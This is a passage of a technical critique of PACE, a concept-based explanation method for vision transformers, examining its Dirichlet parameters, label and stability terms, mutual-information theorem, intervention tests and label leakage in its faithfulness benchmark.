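|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.0099 | 0.67 | 0.0034 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0091 | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.0009 | 0.9995 | 0.000005 |

With $\alpha=0.1$ and counts that sum to 1, the image-level explanation assigns a weight of only 0.1 to a concept that covers the whole image. The patch assignments are clear in both cases, but $\theta_m$ does not show this.

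In PACE's test on synthetic images of coloured squares, 97 per cent of the entries were below the threshold, so $\alpha$ must have been below whichever limit applied, unless Wang and colleagues gave different concepts different values of $\alpha$. A sparsity score can also change sharply when $\alpha$ moves from just below the limit to just above it, because every unused concept crosses the threshold at once, even if no patch changes its concept.

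Using the small counts with a tiny $\alpha$ causes a problem with the digamma function. Suppose that one concept covers half the image and another covers a single patch, perhaps a beak. With counts that sum to 1 and $\alpha=0.001$, the beak concept has a pseudo-count of about 0.006, whose digamma value is −165. The image's shares then favour the large concept by about 163 nats for every patch, including the beak. With counts that sum to 197 and $\alpha=0.2$, which makes unused concepts about equally small, the lead is only about 5 nats. This is a good reason to use $Ja_{mj}$, since attention weights were meant to preserve small features.

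The scale also determines how certain the image-level explanation appears. The Dirichlet distribution gives a share of 0.5 a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{\sum_k\gamma_{mk}+1}}.$$

For the same image, this is 0.035 if the counts sum to 197 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, and 0.35 if they sum to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.001. Neither figure is a measured uncertainty, since the patches aren't independent. Reporting the mean alone is safer.

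### Signs that the matching has failed

The loop always returns probabilities that sum to 1, so a failed match looks like any other explanation. Looking at many images together usually reveals the failure.

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The narrowest concept takes nearly every patch in every image | The determinant outweighs the scaled distances | Recompute $\phi$ with the full density |
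| Broad concepts take the patches with high attention and narrow concepts take the rest | Attention multiplies the distance but not the determinant | Plot each patch's attention against the log-determinant of its concept |
| The broadest concept takes many more patches in new images than in training images | The other covariances fit their training patches too tightly | Compare squared distances in training and held-out images |
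| $\theta_m$ is nearly uniform but the patch assignments are decisive | $\alpha$ is too large for the counts | Compare $K\alpha$ with $S$ |
| $\theta_m$ and the patch assignments are both nearly uniform | A small attention weight multiplies the whole log-density | Set the weight to 1 in the $\phi$ update |
| The explanation changes with the starting values | Feedback between ambiguous patches | Use several starts and keep the one with the highest bound |

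A broad concept can be useful if it collects nondescript patches and leaves the other concepts cleaner. In a theoretical analysis of VALC, Wang and colleagues assume one extra concept of this kind, much broader than the rest and near the centre of the embedding space. A broad concept becomes a problem when it also takes patches that clearly belong to another concept, so the user should look at a random sample of its patches as well as those closest to its centre.

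### Patches that fit no concept

A patch assignment compares the concepts only with each other. Gebru and colleagues point out that the probabilities in any mixture model identify the closest cluster, but not whether any cluster is close. In the two-dimensional example, a patch at (−10, 0) is on the far side of concept 1, 10 standard deviations from its centre. The centre of concept 2 is 13 units away, but concept 2 is wider, so that is only 6.5 of its standard deviations. With equal pseudo-counts, the patch belongs to concept 2 with a probability that differs from 1 by less than a trillionth, even though it resembles neither concept.

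Forced matches can occur when a new image contains something the training images lacked, such as a hand holding a flower. High-norm tokens also cause forced matches if the user removed them from the training data but not from the new image. Wang and colleagues describe no check for such patches in PACE.

The obvious check uses the squared distances that the loop has already computed, without any attention weight. It is better to take the threshold for this check from data than from theory. If a concept were Gaussian and its covariance perfectly known, the squared distances of its patches would average 768 with a standard deviation of 39, and only about one patch in a thousand would exceed 895. In practice, a threshold of 895 is much too strict. For a concept whose covariance comes from 1,000 effective patches, the average squared distance of new patches that belong to it is over 3,300, so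 the check would reject nearly all of them.

1. Run the matching on held-out images from the same source as the training images.
2. For each concept, collect the squared distances of the patches assigned to it and record the 99th percentile.
3. In a new image, flag any patch whose squared distance exceeds the recorded value for every concept.

By construction, this flags at most about 1 per cent of ordinary patches, or two per image. An image with 20 flagged patches contains something the concepts don't cover. If a rare concept has too few held-out patches for a reliable percentile, its patches need checking by eye.

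The explanation can then label flagged patches "no match" and leave them out of $\gamma_m$. It should also report what fraction of the total virtual count they had, because the shares in $\theta_m$ still sum to 1 and a reader would otherwise assume that they cover the whole image. If the flagged patches had 30 per cent of the count, $\theta_m$ describes only the other 70 per cent.

Gebru and colleagues build the check into the model. They treat each point's weight as unknown and infer it from how well the point fits. If the weight has a gamma prior with parameters $r$ and $s$, its expected value for a point that belongs to concept $k$ is

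$$\frac{r+d/2}{s+D_k^2/2}.$$

With $r=s=1$, the patch at (1.4, 0) gets a weight of 1.52 with respect to concept 2, and the patch at (−10, 0) gets 0.09. With these weights, a point far from every centre has little influence on the centres and covariances during training. PACE couldn't replace its attention weights with them, because the two measure different things. A patch of blank background may get a lot of attention and still fit no concept, so reporting both attention and fit is useful in an explanation.

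## Tying the concepts to the model's prediction

When an explanation of the label "albatross" lists the concept "ocean background", a reader could take it to mean any of the following.

| Claim | How to check it | What PACE offers |
|---|---|---|
| Some patches belong to the ocean concept | Compare their embeddings with the concepts | The patch assignments $\phi_{mj}$ |
| Images with more of the ocean concept get the label "albatross" more often | Fit a classifier from concept shares to predicted labels | The label term |
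| The model would give "albatross" a lower score without the ocean concept | Change the embeddings and rerun the model | Nothing |

None of these claims implies the next. Suppose a model uses only feathers to identify birds, but nine in ten albatross photographs show the sea. The ocean concept then predicts the label well, but removing it doesn't change the model's prediction. A concept can also matter without predicting any label. If every bird photograph contains an eye, the eye concept has about the same share in every class, yet the model may rely on it to find the head.

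### The label term

PACE fits a softmax classifier to the labels that the vision transformer predicted. Its input is the average patch assignment $\bar\phi_m=\frac1J\sum_j\phi_{mj}$, and each class $n$ has a vector $\eta_n$ with one coefficient per concept:

$$p(\hat y_m=n)=\frac{\exp(\eta_n^T\bar\phi_m)}{\sum_{n'}\exp(\eta_{n'}^T\bar\phi_m)}.$$

The label term $L_f$ is the logarithm of this probability for the predicted class. Its gradient with respect to one patch's assignment is

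$$\frac{\partial L_f}{\partial\phi_{mj}}=\frac1J\Big(\eta_{\hat y}-\sum_n p_n\eta_n\Big),$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that the classifier currently gives to class $n$. PACE adds this vector to the exponent in the update for $\phi_{mj}$, so a patch moves towards concepts that favour the predicted class. In the derivation, Wang and colleagues print $1/N$ at one point, where $N$ is the number of classes, but their final update has the correct $1/J$. The slip would hardly matter for CUB, with 200 classes and 197 tokens. On their two-class dataset of coloured squares, it would make the label's influence about 100 times too strong.

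Here is an invented case with two classes and three concepts.

| | Ocean | Brown feather | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for albatross | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Coefficient for auklet | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Share of this image | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The scores are 5.2 for albatross and 3.7 for auklet, so the classifier gives albatross a probability of 0.82. If the vision transformer predicted albatross, the gradient before division by $J$ is 0.18 for ocean, 0.73 for brown feather and −0.55 for rock. After division by $J = 197$, the difference between brown feather and rock is 0.0065 nats. For a patch that fits both concepts equally well, this raises the odds of brown feather over rock by 0.65 per cent.

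This pull is very weak. In the earlier example of two concepts whose variances differ by 10 per cent, the full density favoured the correct one by about 1.8 nats. To overturn that, the label gradient before division would have to differ by about 350 between the two concepts. The label term can therefore decide the assignment of a patch that lies almost exactly between two concepts, but it mainly produces the coefficients and can't do much to turn clusters of similar-looking patches into clusters that matter for the prediction.

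The formula for $L_f$ also contains an approximation. The imagined process draws the label from the average of the patches' actual concepts, $\bar z_m$, but PACE replaces this random average with its mean, $\bar\phi_m$. Because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, the replacement makes $L_f$ too high. The error is negligible for moderate coefficients, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but the bound they base this on is wrong. They state that every entry of the covariance matrix of $\bar z_m$ lies between 0 and $1/J^2$. The variance of concept $k$'s share is $\frac{1}{J^2}\sum_j\phi_{mjk}(1-\phi_{mjk})$, which can reach $1/(4J)$, about 49 times their limit, and the entries for pairs of concepts are zero or negative. If a class's coefficients span a range of 10, the omitted correction is at most 0.06 nats, but with a range of 50 it could be 1.6.

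### Ranking concepts for a class

A concept's contribution to one class's lead over another is the difference between its coefficients for the two classes, multiplied by its share of the image. In the example, the differences between albatross and auklet are 1 for ocean, 4 for brown feather and −3 for rock. Multiplied by the shares, they contribute 0.6, 1.2 and −0.3 to the albatross's lead of 1.5, so brown feather contributes the most. Sorting the albatross coefficients alone would put ocean first, with a coefficient of 6, although ocean does little to separate the two birds because its coefficient for auklet is 5.

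More generally, the raw coefficients are arbitrary because adding the same vector to every class's coefficients shifts all of an image's scores by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. A concept's coefficient for one class is therefore meaningful only relative to its coefficients for the other classes. With two classes, one can subtract one class's coefficients from the other's, and with more, it is simplest to subtract each concept's average over all classes from its coefficients.

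Since the shares sum to 1, one concept's share can shrink only if another's grows. If a share of 0.1 moves from ocean to rock, the albatross's lead falls by 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 0.4. If it moves to brown feather instead, the lead rises by 0.3. The ocean's contribution is therefore defined only relative to the concept that would replace it.

Readers can also easily multiply the coefficients by the wrong shares. PACE fits the coefficients to $\bar\phi_m$, which weights all patches equally, but the explanation shows $\theta_m$, which uses attention. In the earlier example, the beak covers two patches and gets a fifth of the attention, so its share is about 0.2 in $\theta_m$ but 0.01 in $\bar\phi_m$. Its contribution to the fitted score is its coefficient times 0.01.

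On CUB, the classifier has 100 coefficients and about 30 training images per species. If two concepts usually occur together, such as sea and long wings, the classifier can shift weight from one to the other and still predict the labels almost as well. Before publishing a ranking of concepts, a user should refit the classifier with a penalty on large coefficients, repeat the fit on random resamples of the images, and report only the concepts that stay near the top.

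Wang and colleagues show the top three concepts for each of several classes and describe the albatross's three as "crucial for classifying" it, but they don't give the formula they used to rank them. A concept they name "front light" is in the top three for both an Acura sedan and an Audi convertible, as one would expect if they ranked concepts by how much of each the images contain. If both lists refer to the same cluster, that concept may not help predict which of the two cars the model will choose.

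### The stability term

PACE also tries to give an image and an altered copy of it similar concepts. For image $m$ and its copy, whose average assignment is $\bar\phi'_m$, Wang and colleagues define

$$p(y_s=1)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta^T(\bar\phi_m\circ\bar\phi'_m)\big)}{\sum_{f\neq m}\exp\big(\beta^T(\bar\phi_m\circ\bar\phi_f)\big)},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\beta$ holds one learned weight per concept. The numerator is large when the image and its copy share concepts. The denominator does the same for the image and all the other images, so PACE can't satisfy the term by giving every picture the same explanation. The stability term $L_s$ is the logarithm of the ratio.

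The denominator leaves out the pair in the numerator, so the ratio can exceed 1 and isn't a probability. For example, suppose there are two concepts with weights of 10, an image with shares (0.9, 0.1), a copy with (0.8, 0.2) and two other images with (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). The numerator is $e^{7.4}=1636$ and the denominator is $e^{1.8}+e^{5}=154$, so the ratio is 10.6. Adding the numerator to the denominator corrects it to 0.91.

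Training with the printed version can still pull images and their copies together. But its logarithm has no upper limit, so if copies resemble their originals more than other images do, the objective can keep rising just because $\beta$ grows. With the corrected denominator, the term can't exceed zero, and increasing $\beta$ adds less to it as the ratio approaches 1.

The printed gradient has a more serious fault. Differentiating $L_s$ gives one value per concept,

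$$\frac{\partial L_s}{\partial\bar\phi_m}=\beta\circ\bar\phi'_m-\sum_{f\neq m}w_f\,(\beta\circ\bar\phi_f),$$

where $w_f$ is image $f$'s share of the denominator. Wang and colleagues print $\beta^T\bar\phi'_m$ and $\beta^T\bar\phi_f$ instead, which are single numbers. Adding the same number to every concept's exponent multiplies all the entries of $\phi_{mj}$ by the same factor, and the rescaling to a sum of 1 removes it. In the example, the correct gradient is (3.2, −3.2), which moves the image towards the first concept, as in the copy. The printed one is 10 − 10 = 0 for both. An implementation that follows the printed formula would therefore train $\beta$, but the stability term would have no effect on the assignments or the concepts. (The published code may of course use automatic differentiation and get this right.) Even the correct gradient is small after division by $J$, at 0.016 nats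 per patch.

As another side effect, the term works against learning what a class has in common, because the "other images" include pictures of the same class. In the dataset of coloured squares, half of them are of the same class, so the term pushes PACE towards making two red and yellow images less alike in their concepts.

A stability term that is too strong can hide a real sensitivity of the model. The copies are made by cropping the image and distorting its colours, following an image-training method. If a colour shift turns a purple flower pink and changes the vision transformer's embeddings, a faithful explanation should change too. For a new image, it is cleaner to leave out both the label and the stability term. The assignments then depend only on the image's own embeddings and attention, and the explanation doesn't use the label it is supposed to account for.

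### What the mutual information theorem establishes

Wang and colleagues support PACE's design with a theorem about mutual information. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures, in nats, how much knowing $X$ tells us about $Y$ on average, and it is zero if the two are independent. The theorem states that PACE's objective $L=L_e+L_f+L_s$, where $L_e$ covers the embeddings, satisfies

$$L\le I(e_m;\theta_m,\phi_m)+I(\hat y_m;\phi_m)+I(\phi_m;\phi'_m)+C$$

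for some constant $C$. They conclude that maximising the objective is equivalent to maximising the sum of the three kinds of mutual information.

The part of the proof about embeddings is nearly right. It first discards a term on the grounds that the expected logarithm of $q(\theta_m,\phi_m)$ can't be positive. For a continuous variable it can, because a density may exceed 1. The uniform Dirichlet distribution over 100 concepts has a log-density of 359. The step survives if one discards the correct quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximate distribution and the prior, which is never negative and enters the objective with a minus sign. The proof then uses a standard identity,

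$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(e\mid\theta,z)]=I(e;\theta,z)-H(e)-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(e\mid\theta,z)\,\|\,p(e\mid\theta,z)\big)\big],$$

where $H(e)$ is the entropy of the embeddings, a constant. Dropping the last term gives the bound. The variable here has to be $z$, the concept drawn for each patch, as Wang and colleagues write it in VALC's version of the theorem, which consists of this part alone. The assignment $\phi$ is an exact function of the embeddings, and the mutual information between a continuous variable and an exact function of it is usually infinite, which would make the bound true and empty.

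The identity also needs $p(e\mid\theta,z)$ to be a proper density, and a Gaussian raised to the power of an attention weight $a$ isn't one. Its integral satisfies

$$\log\int\mathcal{N}(e\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)^a\,de=\frac{1-a}{2}\big(d\log2\pi+\log|\Sigma_k|\big)-\frac d2\log a.$$

For a patch with average attention and a covariance with determinant 1, this is about 2,700 nats. This term belongs on the right-hand side of the bound, and it changes whenever PACE updates a covariance. The bound therefore holds as stated if all weights are 1. With attention weights, it also needs a limit on the size of the covariances, and $C$ becomes very large.

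The argument for the label term establishes almost nothing. It starts from the assumption that every coefficient lies between −1 and 1, which implies $L_f\le\eta_{\hat y}^T\bar\phi_m\le1$ (with two classes, a safe upper bound on $L_f$ is 1.31). The next step is to bound this by $I(\hat y_m;\phi_m)+C_1$. Mutual information is never negative, so the inequality holds for a large enough $C_1$, but it would also hold with any other nonnegative quantity in place of the mutual information. The assumption about the coefficients is also unnecessary, since $L_f$ is the logarithm of a probability and can't exceed zero.

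It would also cripple the classifier. With 200 classes and coefficients between −1 and 1, the highest probability that any class can get is

$$\frac{e}{e+199\,e^{-1}}=0.036.$$

The proof for the stability term has the same structure. Because the entries of $\beta$ are between 0 and 1, $L_s$ is at most 1, and a suitable constant completes the proof.

A better argument for the label term is available. The identity used for the embeddings, applied to labels, gives

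$$I(\hat y;\bar\phi)\ge H(\hat y)+\mathbb{E}[L_f],$$

with no restriction on the coefficients. If a model predicts 200 species about equally often, $H(\hat y)=\log200=5.3$ nats. If $L_f$ then averages −2 on new images, assigned without using the label, the concepts carry at least 3.3 nats of information about it. The usual contrastive loss has a similar guarantee, but only if the denominator includes the matching pair and the other candidates are altered copies too.

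Even a fully repaired theorem would only show that the total mutual information is at least $L-C$, where $L$ is the objective. It wouldn't show that maximising the objective is equivalent to maximising the mutual information. Suppose one set of concepts has an objective of 5 and mutual information of 6, and another has 4 and 10. Both satisfy the bound with $C=0$, but PACE would choose the first set, which has less mutual information. A lower bound on the total also doesn't guarantee anything about a single term. Mutual information with the label measures association, so even a high value can't show whether the model uses the concepts.

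### Measuring the effect on the output

Testing whether a prediction depends on a concept requires intervening in the model. The basic test, deletion, removes the concept from the embeddings, runs the remaining layers and measures how far the class score falls. Insertion starts with all concepts removed and restores them one at a time. With many concepts, both tests follow the order of estimated importance and plot the score against the number removed or restored. A good ranking makes the score fall early under deletion and rise early under insertion.

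The two can disagree when concepts are redundant. Suppose an image contains two concepts in amounts $A$ and $B$, each from 0 to 1, and the class score is $1-(1-A)(1-B)$, so that either concept alone can raise the score to 1.

| Measure | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when it is deleted alone | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of the score with both present | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in score when it is inserted alone | 1 | 1 |
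| Total Sobol index | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The Sobol index in the last row is the measure used by CRAFT, the rival method that factorises activations. CRAFT writes the activations as sums of concept vectors, multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of scores $Y$. The total Sobol index of concept $k$ is

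$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M_{-k})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{-k}$ holds the multipliers of all the other concepts. It is the part of the variance that remains, on average, when only concept $k$'s multiplier varies. Here it is (4/144)/(7/144) = 0.57 for each concept. The indices sum to more than 1 because both concepts get credit for their interaction. The index finds redundant concepts that deletion misses, but it has no sign, so a concept that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it.

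Canizales and colleagues deal with redundancy by searching for sets of concepts. Their contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction, which in the example would be $A$ and $B$ together. Their abductive explanation is a minimal set that is enough to keep the prediction when all other concepts are removed, so $A$ alone would be one such explanation and $B$ alone another. For one group of ship photographs, "harbour" alone was enough, which suggests that a model can rely on a ship's surroundings.

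An exhaustive search over 100 concepts would cover $2^{100}$ sets. Canizales and colleagues reduce the work by assuming that restoring a concept never moves the model away from its original prediction, so they can test each candidate set with one run of the model's final part. Testing all pairs of 100 concepts then takes 4,950 runs per image. They report evidence for the assumption, but a concept that counts against the class would violate it.

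Gradients take less computation. TCAV, which represents a concept as a direction $v$, computes the directional derivative $\nabla g_n(x)^Tv$, where $g_n$ is the part of the network that turns internal vectors $x$ into the score for class $n$. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images with a positive derivative. It doesn't measure the derivative's size, so a concept that raises the class score by a negligible amount in every image still gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.

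Eggen and colleagues adapted TCAV to the tokens of ViT-Base. They multiplied each token's directional derivative by the attention that the CLS token pays to that token, then averaged over tokens. For each concept they learned 50 directions, each from 120 images of the concept and 120 images of other concepts, and tested whether the resulting scores differed from 0.5. Derivatives varied a lot between tokens in early layers and much less in deep ones, while attention was nearly uniform in early layers and more concentrated in deep ones. They suspect that self-attention spreads information about a concept to tokens that don't show it. If so, a patch's membership of a concept in PACE may not match its influence through that concept in the deep layers, where users are most likely to fit the clusters.

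Their attention weighting also has a drawback at the end of the network. If the gradient refers to the vectors entering the last layer, it already contains the attention weight as a factor, because the layer multiplies each patch by that weight. Multiplying by it again counts attention twice. For PACE it seems better to use the gradient alone. If deletion would replace patch $j$'s embedding with $r_j$, the first-order estimate of the fall in the score is

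$$\sum_j\phi_{mjk}\,\big(\nabla_{e_{mj}}g_n\big)^T(e_{mj}-r_j).$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every concept, which can narrow 100 concepts down to a few candidates. These should then be confirmed by deletion, because a concept that matters can have a zero gradient, as in the redundancy example.

### VALC's editing experiments

PACE's authors did intervene on embeddings in their work on text. To edit an embedding $e$, Wang and colleagues first approximate it as a mixture of VALC's concept centres,

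$$\min_x\Big\lVert\sum_kx_k\mu_k-e\Big\rVert^2,\qquad x_k\ge0,\quad\sum_kx_k=1,$$

and then subtract $\omega x_k\mu_k$ for one concept $k$, where $\omega$ sets the strength of the edit. They trained a classifier on fixed BERT embeddings, edited the CLS embedding of each document and measured accuracy again. BERTopic and CETopic, two methods that cluster sentence embeddings, assign whole words to topics, so for those the researchers deleted the words. For the attribution methods SHAP and LIME, they changed a single one of the CLS embedding's 768 coordinates by subtracting its average over the batch.

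| Accuracy (%) | 20 Newsgroups | M10 | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 51.3 | 69.7 | 93.7 |
| VALC, random concept | 51.1 | 69.8 | 93.7 |
| VALC, $\omega=1$ | 54.6 | 73.6 | 95.5 |
| VALC, best $\omega$ | 62.5 | 80.7 | 96.4 |
| CETopic | 61.9 | 79.2 | 96.9 |
| BERTopic | 60.8 | 76.8 | 95.5 |
| One coordinate (SHAP and LIME) | 61.7 | 75.6 | 96.0 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 64.4 | 82.5 | 97.8 |

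The gain of 11 percentage points on two datasets is less impressive than it looks, because the algorithm uses the correct labels to choose its edits. For each document, it tries all the concepts and keeps the edit that brings the classifier's output closest to the document's own label. Many of the $x_k$ will usually be zero, and editing one of these leaves the embedding unchanged, so the best edit can't increase the loss. With 100 attempts per document, even arbitrary edits would correct many errors. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of producing the right label, 63 per cent of the errors would disappear.

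The result for single coordinates supports this reading. A coordinate of a BERT embedding isn't a concept in any ordinary sense, yet changing one raised accuracy on 20 Newsgroups by 10.5 points, against 11.3 for VALC. On M10, VALC's lead is larger (11.0 points against 5.9), so the centres may be useful directions for editing. The random row can't confirm this because, unlike in the other rows, the concept is chosen without using the label and $\omega x_k$ is fixed at 0.01, a tiny edit. A proper control would replace the centres with random vectors of the same length, but still choose among them by label and tune $\omega$.

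Another problem is that the experiment tests whether subtracting a concept can correct a mistake, not how important the concept is to a prediction. Explaining a prediction requires testing whether the model would still have made it without the concept. That test should measure the change in the predicted class's score and shouldn't use the true label.

Subtracting a centre also removes too much, because it removes the large component that all embeddings share. Suppose two concepts have their centres at (10, 1) and (10, −1). Subtracting the first centre from an embedding at (10, 1) leaves (0, 0), which is far from every embedding the classifier was trained on. The part specific to the first concept is the difference between its centre and the overall mean of (10, 0), which is (0, 1). Subtracting only that part gives (10, 0), which is close to typical embeddings but belongs to neither concept.

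### Removing a Gaussian concept from patches

VALC's edit uses the centres and ignores the covariances. A Gaussian concept is a region of the embedding space, so removing it means moving its patches somewhere else. The simplest way is to shift them,

$$e'_{mj}=e_{mj}-\phi_{mjk}(\mu_k-\mu_r),$$

where $\mu_r$ is the mean of some reference group, such as all patches that don't belong to concept $k$. A patch with an assignment of 0.5 moves half the distance.

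Shifting a concept's patches to the reference mean preserves their spread, which later layers could respond to. In one dimension, suppose the concept has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and the reference group has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. After the shift, most of the concept's patches lie within about 1 of 0, closer together than the reference patches. The map $e'=\mu_r+A(e-\mu_k)$ also matches the spread if the matrix $A$ is chosen so that $A\Sigma_kA^T$ equals the reference covariance. It moves a patch at 6 to 3 instead of 1. But this map magnifies errors in the estimated covariance, so it needs a shrunken estimate. With 1,000 effective patches, the estimated variance in the worst direction was 0.02 where the true value was 1, so without shrinkage the map would stretch a new patch's deviation in that direction about sevenfold.

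A third way is to replace the embedding with that of a real patch from another image, taken from the same position because patch embeddings encode position. This guarantees a realistic vector, but the vector also contains information about the image it came from, possibly including that image's class, so the test should average over many replacement patches.

Erasure methods designed for directions are a poorer fit. LEACE, one of the three that Canizales and colleagues compare, changes embeddings as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can detect the concept. It would do nothing to a concept that has the same centre as the other patches but a different spread, because a linear classifier trained to separate them would have no difference in means to use. The model's later layers aren't linear, so they might still detect the difference in spread.

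The results depend a great deal on how concepts are erased. For correctly classified cars in one network, the same search by Canizales and colleagues found an average of 1,602 minimal sets per image that changed the prediction when they made embeddings orthogonal to the erased concepts, 167 with LEACE, and 56 with SPLiCE, which rebuilds each embedding from a few named concepts. SPLiCE alters the embedding even when it erases nothing, and for another network this changed the prediction so often that they dropped SPLiCE. The value used as a replacement matters just as much. In the earlier example of a single attention head, patch 1 had the value 2 and an attention weight of 0.5, and the class score was three times the head's output. Setting the patch to zero lowered the score by 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. If an average patch had the value 1.5, replacing patch 1 with that value would lower the score by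 only 3 × 0.5 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.75.

A test on PACE's concepts could therefore go as follows.

1. Merge duplicate concepts, since deleting one of two copies leaves the other in place.
2. Take the patch vectors at a layer that still has a path to the prediction, pass them through the editing code with nothing removed, and check that the scores don't change.
3. Remove one concept and run the remaining layers, letting the model recompute its attention weights.
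4. Record the score of the originally predicted class minus that of the runner-up.
5. As a control, move equally many patches of other concepts by the same distances in random directions.
6. Repeat over many images and compare the average fall with that of the control.

The control is essential because any large disturbance may lower the score. If removing the ocean concept lowers the score by 1.2 and the control lowers it by 1.0, most of the effect comes from the disturbance. The control should also match how much attention the patches receive from the CLS token, so that a concept doesn't look important just because of that attention.

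A fall much larger than the control's is good evidence that the model uses what it encodes in those patches. A smaller fall is harder to interpret, because other patches may carry the same information, and by the last layer the CLS token has probably collected most of it already. Repeating the test in an earlier layer would help distinguish these explanations, but the user would have to fit new concepts there, because clusters may differ between layers.

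## Testing the explanations

Wang and colleagues proposed five criteria for a trustworthy explanation and compared PACE with five other methods. Three of the criteria are measurements, and the other two, multi-level structure and parsimony, describe a method's design. They didn't remove PACE's concepts and rerun the model, which would have tested whether the model uses those concepts.

### The five criteria

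- Linear faithfulness is the accuracy with which a logistic regression on $\theta_m$ recovers the label that the vision transformer predicted. The regression learns from the training images, and its score on $M$ test images is

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LR}(\theta_m)=\hat y_m\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

- Stability compares an image with an altered copy, whose concept vector is $\theta'_m$. Lower is better:

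$$\frac{\lVert\theta_m-\theta'_m\rVert}{\lVert\theta_m\rVert}.$$

- Sparsity is the proportion of concepts with almost no share in the image. Higher is better:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\Big[|\theta_{mk}|<\frac{0.1}{K}\Big].$$

- Multi-level structure requires explanations at all three of PACE's levels: dataset, image and patch. A method gets "Full", "Partial" or "No".
- Parsimony is the total number of concepts, $K$. Lower is better.

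Wang and colleagues use two small examples to distinguish sparsity from parsimony. In the first, three images have the concept vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and the fourth concept's centre is the average of the other three. The explanations are sparse because each image uses a single concept, but they are not parsimonious because the fourth concept is redundant. In the second, the vectors are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). No concept is redundant, but every image uses two of the three.

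The sparsity formula gives 0.75 for the redundant set and 0.33 for the other. Deleting the redundant concept would lower 0.75 to 0.67, so unneeded concepts raise the score. This affects PACE's best sparsity score, 0.97 on the synthetic images of coloured squares. PACE had 100 concepts, so this score means it used about three per image. An ideal explainer with one concept for each of the four colours and one for the black background would also use three per image, but would score 0.40.

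### The experiment and its results

The model in every test was ViT-Base, trained separately for each dataset.

| Dataset | Subject | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Synthetic coloured squares | 2 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Flower | Flowers | 102 | 7,169 | 1,020 |
| Cars | Car models | 196 | 8,144 | 8,041 |
| CUB | Bird species | 200 | 5,994 | 5,794 |

Wang and colleagues make each Color image by enlarging a 2 by 2 grid of pixels to 224 by 224, with gradual transitions and some random noise. One class contains red and yellow, and the other contains green and blue.

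Of the five methods compared with the paper's own, only CRAFT finds concepts. The other four are attribution methods, which score how much each input contributes to a prediction. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs by Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered versions of the input. Saliency uses the gradient of the class score. AGI (adversarial gradient integration) adds up gradients along a path from an image altered to mislead the network. Because these four methods don't produce concepts, the researchers treated the 768 dimensions of the embeddings as "quasi-concepts" and used the attribution scores as $\theta_m$.

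The table gives faithfulness for each dataset and the averages over all four for stability and sparsity.

| Method | Color | Flower | Cars | CUB | Stability (lower is better) | Sparsity | Levels | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 2.02 | 0.23 | No | 768 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.57 | 0.55 | No | 768 |
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.00 | No | 768 |
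| AGI | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1.74 | 0.04 | No | 768 |
| CRAFT | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.85 | 0.23 | Partial | 100 |
| PACE | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.64 | Full | 100 |

PACE has the best average on all three measurements. Its largest lead in faithfulness is 23 points, on Flower, but it ties with Saliency on Cars and with both Saliency and AGI on Color. Its lead in sparsity comes from the synthetic data. On the three photographic datasets alone, PACE averages 0.53 and LIME 0.54.

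The method's designers reported these results in 2024, for one size of one model. The test sets are large enough that chance in the choice of test images can't explain the lead on CUB (0.56 against 0.49, with a standard error below 0.01 for each score). But the designers don't report how much scores vary between training runs, and that variation could be larger than the standard error.

Wang and colleagues call 0.50 "already very high" for a dataset with nearly 200 classes, and it is high compared with the 0.005 expected from guessing. However, a logistic regression on the CLS vector could get close to 1.00, because ViT-Base computes the label with a linear classifier on that vector. On Cars, the concept shares lose enough information that the regression gets half of the predictions wrong. Flower may be easier partly because it has about 70 training images per class, compared with 42 for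 Cars and 30 for CUB.

### Recovering a label that the explainer has already seen

PACE takes the predicted label as an input when it infers $\theta_m$ for a test image. The faithfulness score then measures how well $\theta_m$ recovers that label, so the test is circular.

A hypothetical explainer could score well on faithfulness, sparsity and stability while giving no information about the image beyond its predicted label. It would assign each class its own pair of concepts, with a share of 0.5 each. A hundred concepts make 4,950 pairs, more than enough for 200 bird species. A logistic regression on these vectors would recover every label, so faithfulness would be 1.00. Sparsity would be 0.98, and stability would be 0, the best possible score, for every altered copy that keeps its predicted label.

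This problem is known as label leakage. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved that an explanation computed from the true label can predict that label better than the complete input does, and that an explanation computed from the predicted label can make that label look more likely than it is. In their example, a patient has a 55 per cent chance of returning to hospital, but the chance may appear to be 80 per cent if the explanation leaves out "denies" from the note "denies chest pain".

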